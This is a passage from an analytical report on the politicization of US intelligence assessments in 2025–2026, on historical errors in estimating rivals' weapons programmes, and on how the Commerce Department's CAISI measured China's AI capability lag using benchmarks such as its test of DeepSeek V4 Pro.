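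Gabbard's office called the press accounts false. *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, by Emily Harding of the Washington think tank CSIS, offers both an innocent and a political explanation. Officials often ask analysts to revisit a judgement, and new interviews with detained migrants may have come in since February. New evidence would justify a second look but would not explain the wish to protect Gabbard and Trump from the document. If the emails are as described, they show a political motive for the rewrite.

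The second memorandum, dated 7 April, reached the same conclusion. Collins accepted some of Kent's edits, but the judgment remained that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts agreed, but added that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. That claim came from detained migrants whom most agencies did not find credible. The memorandum explained in half a page how analysts had weighed such sources. It also listed evidence that would change their minds, such as transfers of weapons. The public paper on Iraq in 2002 left out caveats and dissents of this kind.

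Kent was reportedly pleased with the result and ordered it declassified. ODNI released it on 5 May in response to a public records request. In June, lawyers for Venezuelans facing deportation asked a federal appeals court to consider it, and the government opposed the request. According to ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), the government had relied heavily on a separate FBI report without giving the court the other agencies' contrary view. Recording a dissent beside the majority view does little good if officials can cite the dissenting agency's own report instead.

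#### The removal of the council's leaders

On 13 May, eight days after the release, Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. A spokesperson said they were "unable to provide unbiased intelligence" but gave no examples, according to New India Abroad's *Lawmaker demands explanation from Gabbard for ouster of intelligence analysts*. Officials in her office also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (2025). ICD 203 forbids analysts to let disagreement with a president shape their work, but it doesn't forbid the disagreement itself, so supporting the charge required an example from a paper.

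Curlee describes the removal as punishment for standing by the assessment of the gang. The timing and Gabbard's public criticism of the memorandum support this. But Kent had liked the final version, and *The Washington Post*, quoted by Common Dreams, found it unclear whether either of the removed officials had directly helped to draft it. It is reasonable to infer that the removal was punishment, but that motive is not documented, whereas the motive for the rewrite is.

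No safeguard stopped Gabbard. The standards apply to papers, not appointments, and it is not publicly known whether anyone took Kent's emails to the ombudsman. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained that Gabbard had not informed Congress and asked her to provide evidence of bias by 21 May. Rick Crawford, a Republican on the same committee, praised her decision.

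Gabbard then moved the council from CIA headquarters to her own. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, she also added an internal group to review sensitive assessments before the agencies discussed them. Her office said the move would guard against politicization. An early review may catch mistakes, but it also gives the director's staff a chance to ask for changes before other agencies have seen the original.

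### Iran and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated them. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged in a preliminary assessment, which soon leaked, that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by only months. Officials replied that the agency had low confidence in this judgement. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said that newer intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. Agencies can honestly disagree so soon after an attack, and the confidence level served its purpose by marking the DIA's figure as provisional.

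On 22 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon cited only a loss of confidence. Curlee writes that the administration fired him because of the damage assessments, but cites no document to support this. Hegseth removed two other senior officers the same day, neither of whom had produced the assessment. The public record therefore does not establish that the agency's unwelcome judgement in June led to Kruse's dismissal. No analytic safeguard covers such a dismissal, and whatever Hegseth's reason was, other analysts could conclude that the assessment cost Kruse his job.

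The 2026 war with Iran raises a different problem, since leaders underestimated at least one danger despite being warned. In July Curlee blamed politicized intelligence for crises "that no one was willing to forecast", including Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. But *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), written that November, notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump that Iran would close the strait, as Pentagon war games had assumed for decades.

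### Clearances and the first staff cuts

Intelligence officers need a security clearance to work, and many former officers need one for jobs with contractors. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials. Most had signed a letter in October 2020 saying that emails attributed to Hunter Biden, the son of Trump's election opponent, might be part of a Russian operation. Trump cited the letter in his order as the reason.

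In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials, including a leading expert on Russia. She accused them of politicizing or weaponizing intelligence but did not publish evidence against each of them. A whistleblower who loses a clearance can appeal to a panel, but the agency's head may ignore its findings. The revocations also damaged intelligence sharing between agencies and with Congress, according to Reuters reporting carried by The Straits Times.

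Employees could still take complaints to the intelligence community's inspector general. But by June 2025, four senior Democrats had accused Gabbard in a letter of interfering with that office's independence (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senior Congressional Intelligence & Defense Leaders Press DNI Gabbard Over Illegal Interference*, 2025).

Gabbard also announced a 25 percent reduction in ODNI staff at a cabinet meeting on 30 April 2025, and the cuts that year came to about 40 percent. Ratcliffe promised to remove more than 1,000 positions from the CIA over several years. Both agencies offered pay and benefits to people who chose to resign.

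Cutting ODNI does not in itself politicize it, and critics had long thought that some of its centres duplicated work at the CIA and FBI. Many intelligence officers nevertheless saw the cuts as part of Trump's campaign against what he called the "deep state". The size of the cuts is documented, but not whether, or how often, posts were cut because of what their holders had written.

### The CIA's 2026 retractions

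On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 of its products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the body that pressed for Team B, had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade. An internal review under the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion, according to CIA (2026). The agency withdrew 17 of the products and reissued two in revised form.

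Ratcliffe's grounds came from ICD 203. He said that the products had fallen short of tradecraft standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". He released redacted versions of three:

| Published | Subject | President at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2015 | Pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa | Obama |
| 8 July 2020 | Shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic as a threat to economic development | Trump |
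| 6 October 2021 | Women's role in radicalising and recruiting white violent extremists | Biden |

The announcement did not identify which standards each paper had failed or which sentences were at fault. The other 16 products remained secret, so nobody outside the government could compare them with the three Ratcliffe chose.

#### The case that Ratcliffe enforced the standards

Ratcliffe argued that there was "absolutely no room for bias" in the CIA's work and that the agency had a duty to correct the record. John Gentry, a former CIA analyst and longtime critic of the agency's internal politics, agreed. In *DEI Effects On CIA Analyses And National Policymaking* (2026), he argues that diversity, equity and inclusion policies introduced ideological assumptions into analysis. He considers the 2021 paper on extremist women the worst example, citing its judgement that women had been "emerging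 as key players" in the movement.

This case has some force. Rules against political bias must also apply to analysts whose politics differ from the president's, and the ombudsman's inquiry into the 2020 election had already criticised career analysts for such bias. Some of the withdrawn papers came from Republican administrations. ICD 203 also requires agencies to evaluate their products, which would be pointless if nobody acted on the results.

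#### The case that the retractions were political

In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026), Joseph Stabile, a doctoral student who studies extremism, defends the 2021 paper. The paper focused on supporters of groups such as the Nordic Resistance Movement, which Trump's own counterterrorism strategy had named in 2018. Stabile also argues that later events supported the paper's warning about women as recruiters and propagandists. Trump's Justice Department publicised the case of Dallas Humber, an American sentenced in 2025 to 30 years in prison for offences including soliciting hate crimes and the murder of federal officials. Humber had produced propaganda for a network called Terrorgram and mentored a Slovak teenager who carried out a deadly attack in Bratislava in 2022.

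Humber's conviction shows that the subject was a real security threat, though one case does not establish a trend and a correct judgement can still appear in a slanted paper. Former officials who read the three papers reportedly found that they reflected the priorities of earlier administrations, with no bias or poor method. ICD 203 requires analysts to write about what matters to policymakers, so a later change of priorities does not by itself make an old paper biased.

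The choice of reviewers adds to the doubt. Trump's appointees to the advisory board included Devin Nunes, a former congressman known for disputing intelligence on Russian interference in 2016, and Katie Miller, a former administration official married to Stephen Miller. The release included no response from the people who wrote the papers. Curlee calls the standards a "pretext" and wants Congress to require that its intelligence committees receive a written reason for every retraction, along with any dissents.

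In July 2026, the White House released a CIA note on China with its 2020 election records. The note has no date or sources, so it also seems unlikely to meet the standards that the 19 products allegedly failed. A more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela in the same release gave its date and authoring office. Because the White House chose what to release, the contrast is weaker evidence about Ratcliffe than about the administration as a whole.

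The retractions record a decision and an official explanation. They do not prove that Ratcliffe wanted to punish anyone, and he announced no dismissals with them. But an analyst now has to consider that a future director may publicly disown today's work, perhaps without saying which sentence was wrong.

### Was earlier analysis politicized too?

The administration says it is repairing damage that others did, and some of its complaints are well founded. In 2025 Ratcliffe reviewed the assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. His review found that the team that wrote it had rushed the work, kept information from colleagues who should have seen it, and included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over senior analysts' objections. Curlee accepts that these were real problems, but adds that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had endorsed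 the assessment, and that correcting its method did not require a criminal investigation of John Brennan, who was CIA director when it was written.

A more serious allegation is that CIA managers overruled their own experts on the origin of COVID-19. James Erdman, a CIA operations officer, made this allegation under oath before a Senate committee on 13 May 2026. The next day Paul and Johnson (2026), the Republican senators leading the inquiry, sent Erdman's written testimony to Ratcliffe and warned him not to retaliate against Erdman. Erdman had served on a task force that Gabbard created to investigate past politicization and other subjects.

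By his account, a team of ten at the CIA was re-examining the question in late 2022. Eight favoured a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. Managers then told the team to reassess because of a new intelligence report. In March 2023 a majority still favoured an accident, including six of the seven technical experts. Managers without that expertise then replaced the conclusion with "we may never precisely know the origin" of the virus. Someone edited the draft at 1:53 a.m., and its change history did not show who.

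Two analysts complained to the ombudsman. Erdman does not describe any response, but says that analysts who favoured the accident explanation later lost their posts in the CIA's weapons centre, while the managers were promoted. If this is accurate, the ombudsman failed to protect the analysts or their judgement two years before the Venezuela case. The managers could have published the team's view alongside their own doubts, in line with ICD 203's standard on alternatives.

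Most of this evidence is second-hand. Erdman relied on whistleblowers and on internal documents that the public has not seen, and he says that the CIA refused to hand over others. His testimony also calls a pandemic exercise in October 2019 "curiously similar" to what followed, but gives no evidence of a connection. The CIA's side is missing, and its managers may honestly have thought that a low-confidence judgement claimed too much, since other agencies disagreed about the pandemic's origin.

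Erdman also testified that in November 2024 CIA leaders told analysts to choose between a laboratory accident and a natural origin, although there was little new information. The agency then judged an accident more likely, with low confidence. By this account, managers pushed analysts towards "we may never know" in 2023 and away from it in 2024. The second instruction did not dictate the answer, but anyone who objects to managers changing a conclusion without new evidence should want both instructions explained.

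### A new director in 2026

Gabbard resigned in 2026, citing family reasons. In June Trump appointed Bill Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no intelligence experience. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that he asked for a list of every ODNI employee so that he could decide whom to fire. He soon dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council, along with the head of the office that oversaw it.

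The Senate normally has to confirm a director and can reject an unsuitable one, but an acting director can serve for up to 210 days without confirmation. Trump told *The Wall Street Journal* that an acting official was "less shackled", and urged Pulte to start firing people before a permanent successor arrived. These remarks explain the timing of the cuts, but they do not show whether Pulte chose people to fire because of their analysis.

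Congress did have leverage. Lawmakers who were unwilling to let Pulte control an important surveillance power allowed the law behind it, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to expire. Trump had nominated Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, under similar pressure, but then ordered him not to attend the first confirmation hearing.

The Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July 2026 by 51 votes to 47, with no Democratic support, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). Democrats complained that he had avoided saying who won the 2020 election. On the day of the vote, Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals that would leave ODNI's staff about 30 percent smaller than weeks earlier. If he was counting from the roughly 1,300 employees ODNI had in early July, about 900 would remain. Clayton was confirmed too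 late to prevent the cuts and inherited a council with far fewer people to coordinate estimates or argue over drafts.

### The House investigations

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. A week later Himes, the House intelligence committee's incoming chairman, told Reuters he would investigate the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies. He plans to examine self-censorship by analysts, firings he considers retaliatory, the agencies' relationships with contractors, and covert activity abroad. He is also trying to declassify internal reports on the effects of the firings.

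A committee chairman can demand documents and testimony that a minority member can only request. But Himes has already promised to "tell the story of the patriots who were fired", which prejudges a question his committee should investigate. The whistleblower complaints about Collins, if they exist, might support or undermine Gabbard's explanation. Pentagon records might show why Hegseth dismissed Kruse, and the advisory board's review and the 16 unreleased products would show whether the CIA applied ICD 203 evenly. Himes could also obtain the drafts and ombudsman complaints from the CIA's 2023 work on COVID-19. Republicans would find it harder to dismiss an inquiry that also looked into politicization under Biden.

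## How accurate were estimates of rivals in earlier technology races?

An inquiry such as the one Himes plans can establish who put pressure on an estimate, but not whether the estimate was right. Checking its accuracy requires comparing the agencies' predictions with what the rival had, and secrecy usually delays that for years. Historians can now make the comparison for four well-known cases.

| Subject | Prediction | What happened | How the truth came out |
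|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | In June 1942, that bombs might fall in 1943 | Germany never built a bomb or a working reactor | Captured papers, November 1944 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | From July 1948, that a bomb was most probable in mid-1953 and possible from mid-1950 | First test on 29 August 1949 | Radioactive debris, September 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | In February 1960, 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 launchers | Satellite photographs and a spy, 1961 |
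| Soviet biological weapons | No public figure, but many Western officials thought the threat slight | More than 40 sites and thousands of staff | Defectors, 1989 and 1992 |

### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist supervising early work on the American bomb, wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. If the Germans knew as much as the Americans, Compton warned, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bomb was due.

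Houghton (2013) sets out the grounds for this fear in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In Czechoslovakia, Germany had seized Europe's most productive uranium mine, and in Norway, Europe's only plant for making heavy water, which is useful in reactors. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had turned down several American jobs in 1939 and returned to Germany.

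All of this showed that Germany had the means to attempt a bomb, but not how far it had got. The Americans inferred the rest from their own experience. Early in 1942 they found that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought, and they assumed the Germans could find this out too. In July Compton passed on "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had already achieved a nuclear chain reaction, which they never did.

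The American bomb project gained most from the fear. Houghton says it prompted Bush to ask President Roosevelt that June for approval to move the project from experiments to production, which Roosevelt gave. But the scientists who raised the alarm seem to have believed it. Some sent their families out of Chicago before Christmas 1942 because they expected Germany to drop radioactive material on the city.

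By the end of that year the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. A British spy, Paul Rosbaud, may have reported this at the time, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* describes the evidence as thin. The Americans found out in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists following the Allied armies, reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers there showing that Germany had no atomic weapons. He recalled that German reactor research was also "lagging far behind", in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

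The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, shows that a drastic programme can outlast the estimate that justified it. It began as a race against a German bomb but continued after it was clear that there was none to deter. The government had already built the project's vast factories, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The project became a way to win the war against Japan, even though American intelligence had largely dismissed the possibility of a Japanese bomb, judging that Japan had too little uranium, industry and expertise. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left once it was clear that there was no German bomb, but hardly anyone followed him.

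### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, expecting its first atomic bomb too late. In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought a bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. In July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate as the analysts worked on them.

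Forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb relied heavily on geology. The Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium ore, and analysts used pre-war surveys to estimate how much ore of any kind it had. The surveys had missed usable deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were already mining. Analysts also used the Manhattan Project to judge how fast the Soviets could go, but the Soviets knew that a bomb would work and had spies in the project. As late as 1950, the CIA's analysts still did not believe that the spying had helped.

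The analysts had physical evidence that should have changed their minds, but they kept their theory, as the CIA analysts who studied Iraq's aluminium tubes did. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and shipping papers later showed that some of it went to a Soviet uranium plant. In June 1947 the analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two large reactors. But they reasoned that the known ore could not supply such reactors, and concluded that the programme was going badly.

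The same report also estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb by January 1950 at the earliest, if they progressed as fast as the Americans had. That date was about four months after the first Soviet test, while the report's "most probable" date was nearly four years after it. A president who planned around the earliest date would have been much better prepared.

It is hard to find anyone in Washington who gained from the error. Houghton describes a vicious circle in which, after 1945, the government broke up the centralised organisation that had tracked the German project, and forecasts of a distant date then removed any urgency about rebuilding it. Radioactive debris in the air revealed the test, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days earlier, according to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date. The failure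 was one reason the CIA abolished its Office of Reports and Estimates in late 1950.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. An official estimate that November projected up to 500 operational Soviet intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets rushed. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure to the agencies' earlier prediction of about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. CIA economists studying the serial numbers on the bombers' tails then found that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. This discredited the bomber forecast, and Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "missiles" and kept the 500.

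Analysts later added estimates of factory floor space and production rates, but the number still depended on what they assumed Soviet leaders wanted. The forecasts for mid-1963 fell as evidence arrived:

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Lower end of main forecast |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
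| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | Agreed with main forecast |
| Actual, from later analysis | 91 | | |

The August 1960 figures are for missiles and the others for launchers.

#### Who wanted which number

Each service's estimate of the Soviet force matched its interest. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and gained from a small Soviet force. Their estimates were the closest to the truth, but few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious. An agency's interest is a good reason to check its estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong.

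Companies and politicians also had interests in the estimates. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions and a former secretary of the Air Force, took him to see Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence. An interagency committee under an Air Force colonel found nothing to support the claim, as the Soviets had fired only six intercontinental missiles. Lanphier then reasoned that the official forecast must be wrong, since Convair needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile ready. The forecast was wrong, but it was too high, which did not suit Convair. The Soviets were testing too little to be close to deploying hundreds of missiles.

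Few of the people arguing in public had seen the whole dispute. Democratic senators and strategists at RAND, which worked for the Air Force, heard mainly the Air Force's numbers. The strategists tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles, which they thought was cautious. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap but would not tell Congress about the U-2 spy planes whose photographs supported him. In the 1960 election John F. Kennedy made the gap a major issue while newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection from the National Security Agency. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was mass-producing missiles.

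#### How the dispute ended

For years, analysts argued about Soviet missiles that nobody could find. CIA analysts calculated that deploying 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of such a workforce. The Air Force replied that the intelligence agencies were failing to find the evidence. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, gave briefings on missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and monasteries. Team B later reasoned in much the same way about Soviet submarine detectors.

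Outside experts did not settle the matter either. In August 1959 a panel of engineers and officers led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft met to review the evidence. It had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests since its previous meeting but found only 15. It sensibly concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. When the panel met again in September 1961, with some new members and much better evidence, it estimated that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads.

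Most of the new evidence came from Corona, a secret satellite programme. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The CIA did not consider his report sufficient on its own. But that summer's photographs showed what a real missile base looked like, which let analysts rule out many suspected sites.

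The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), the declassified text of the September revision, puts the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The revision came eight months into Kennedy's presidency, and the Air Force still dissented, insisting on about 50. The Soviet Union actually had four that summer, and the United States was ahead.

### Soviet biological weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons while starting a huge expansion of its own programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. The programme operated partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a commercial drug maker.

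Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, but they underestimated its scale. After an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Soviet leaders doubted that the United States had really stopped its own program when President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. But Nixon's decision had left the impression that such weapons were uncontrollable and not much use, and it was easy to suppose that Soviet leaders agreed.

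The low estimate of Soviet biological weapons suited Moscow. It also threatened no Western budget, because neither the United States nor Britain had a biological arsenal that a Soviet one would have helped to justify. That may be one reason no agency pushed for a higher estimate as the Air Force had on missiles, though the only evidence for this is the contrast between the two cases.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a network of secret laboratories employing several thousand people (Wright, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, obituary in *The Guardian*, 2001). Soviet leaders debated how to continue the cover-up and rebuffed American and British protests (History News Network, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, 2010). Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief, defected in 1992 and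 counts more than forty sites in his memoir, *Biohazard*. Even senior Biopreparat staff knew little about the military's side of the programme, so the full extent of the error is still uncertain.

### Why the estimates went wrong, and what corrected them

The agencies overestimated the German bomb and Soviet missiles, and underestimated the Soviet bomb and Soviet biological weapons. Always assuming the worst would have failed in two of these four cases, and so would always discounting alarm. In the two atomic cases, the errors matched the rival's reputation. American physicists had trained in Germany and revered its science, whereas few people thought the Soviets could match the Manhattan Project's pace. An analyst with a fixed opinion of Chinese engineers, high or low, could make the same mistake about a Chinese AI laboratory.

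The missile gap is the only case in which agencies clearly favoured estimates that served their budgets. It is a strong example because the services were interpreting much the same thin evidence, and those that stood to gain more from a high estimate gave higher ones. The other three errors did not depend on budget pressure, so removing it would not have prevented them.

New evidence settled disputes that years of argument had not, but it often came late. The Strasbourg papers arrived after the United States had built its bomb factories, and Pasechnik defected 17 years after the treaty. Even good evidence sometimes failed to persuade people, as the Bitterfeld calcium shows. Human sources need particular care. Pasechnik told the truth about secret germ laboratories, but a decade later Curveball lied about others. The British could question Pasechnik themselves, and Alibek later supported his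 account. The Americans had neither check on Curveball before the Iraq war.

We can't infer from these four cases how often intelligence agencies are wrong. The cases are famous largely because the errors were large, and they are not a random sample of the thousands of estimates written in those decades. The same files also contain accurate estimates. The September 1961 estimate confirmed the agencies' earlier count of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The office that was wrong about Stalin's bomb also judged correctly, despite much alarm, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West in the late 1940s. Calculating an error rate would require scoring every forecast in a defined period, as Mandel and Barnes did for one Canadian unit.

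## How is a rival's AI progress measured, and where can the result be bent?

Several leading Chinese developers release their AI models as "open weights", files that anyone can download and run. Analysts can therefore test these models directly, an advantage over those who argued about Soviet missiles they had not seen. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, runs the files on its own servers and gives the models the same tasks as their American rivals. In May 2026 it concluded that China's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

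The capability lag is the number of months by which one country's best AI models trail another's. It is easy to understand and repeat, but it depends on many choices about what to test and how. In 2026, people who made different choices arrived at two months, six months or "3 percent" without having to misstate anything.

### What analysts can observe

A released model is the best evidence available, but it shows only what a company had finished and was willing to publish. Analysts have to infer the rest from less direct signs.

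Satellites can photograph data centres and their cooling equipment and electrical substations. Analysts can use the power supply to estimate the maximum number of chips a site can run at once, but not what the chips are doing. They may be training a new model or serving customers of an old one, and some may be switched off. Job advertisements, research papers and staff moves suggest what a laboratory is working on. If its researchers stop publishing, they may have found something valuable or failed.

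Analysts also look for signs of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. American companies hold most of the evidence, because they keep the account records. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

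Evidence of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is more useful for forecasting a rival's progress than for judging its current capability. A model that learned to write software this way can still write software, but a developer that depends on copying may find it hard to overtake the models it copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, attributes much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models. The same report lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses are adopting Chinese models. Both findings can be true, but the word "apparent" could lead readers to discount a capability that customers are already using.

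Unreleased models are the hardest to assess, and they can change the lag considerably. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model eight months after an American company released an equally good one. If the American company had held its model back for six months and the Chinese company for one, the Chinese company finished 13 months later. If those delays were reversed, it finished only three months later.

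The US government knows far more about the American side of this calculation. CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All the evaluations of Chinese models that CAISI published in 2026 came after the models' release.

### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

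CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the clearest public example of how officials calculate a rival's lag. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of scored tasks, in five fields. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by V4 Pro and by two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
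|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real faults) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
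| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| | **Overall score** | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the benchmarks. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on three others (the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), which account for most of the overall gap.

#### What 460 points mean

CAISI combines the results using a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability p that a model solves a task is then

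p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model has probability p of solving a task, its odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50 percent chance of solving it. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities.

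CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. In a July evaluation, CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which gives about 14. The difference is only rounding, since 200 points on the July version multiply the odds by 3.16.

At a ratio of 14, V4 Pro would have about a 7 percent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 88 percent of the time.

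A single ability score works best when the same tasks are hard for every model, and the table shows that this is only partly true. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests but lost heavily on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The score also depends on CAISI's choice to weight each field equally, which gives ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks, as much influence as the three mathematics tests together.

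#### From points to months

CAISI measured the gap in months by finding when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's successive best models, and the Chinese line ran roughly eight months behind the American one.

The statistical error in this figure is small. If GPT-5 scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 about eight months later, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of American progress. But that margin doesn't cover uncertainty about whether CAISI chose the right tests.

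The choice of tests mattered much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The six-month gap between the two results came from testing the same model on different tasks. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek invented its scores, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result when checking its own set-up.

### Private tests and the widening gap

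DeepSeek's tests could overstate V4 Pro's abilities in at least two ways. A company can choose which results to report after seeing them all. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce an answer it could not work out.

CAISI guarded against both. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick tests on which V4 Pro did badly. It also included two benchmarks that developers were unlikely to have trained on: PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen. Committing in advance is the procedure's best protection against a politically convenient result, because the people choosing the tests can't know whom the tests will favour.

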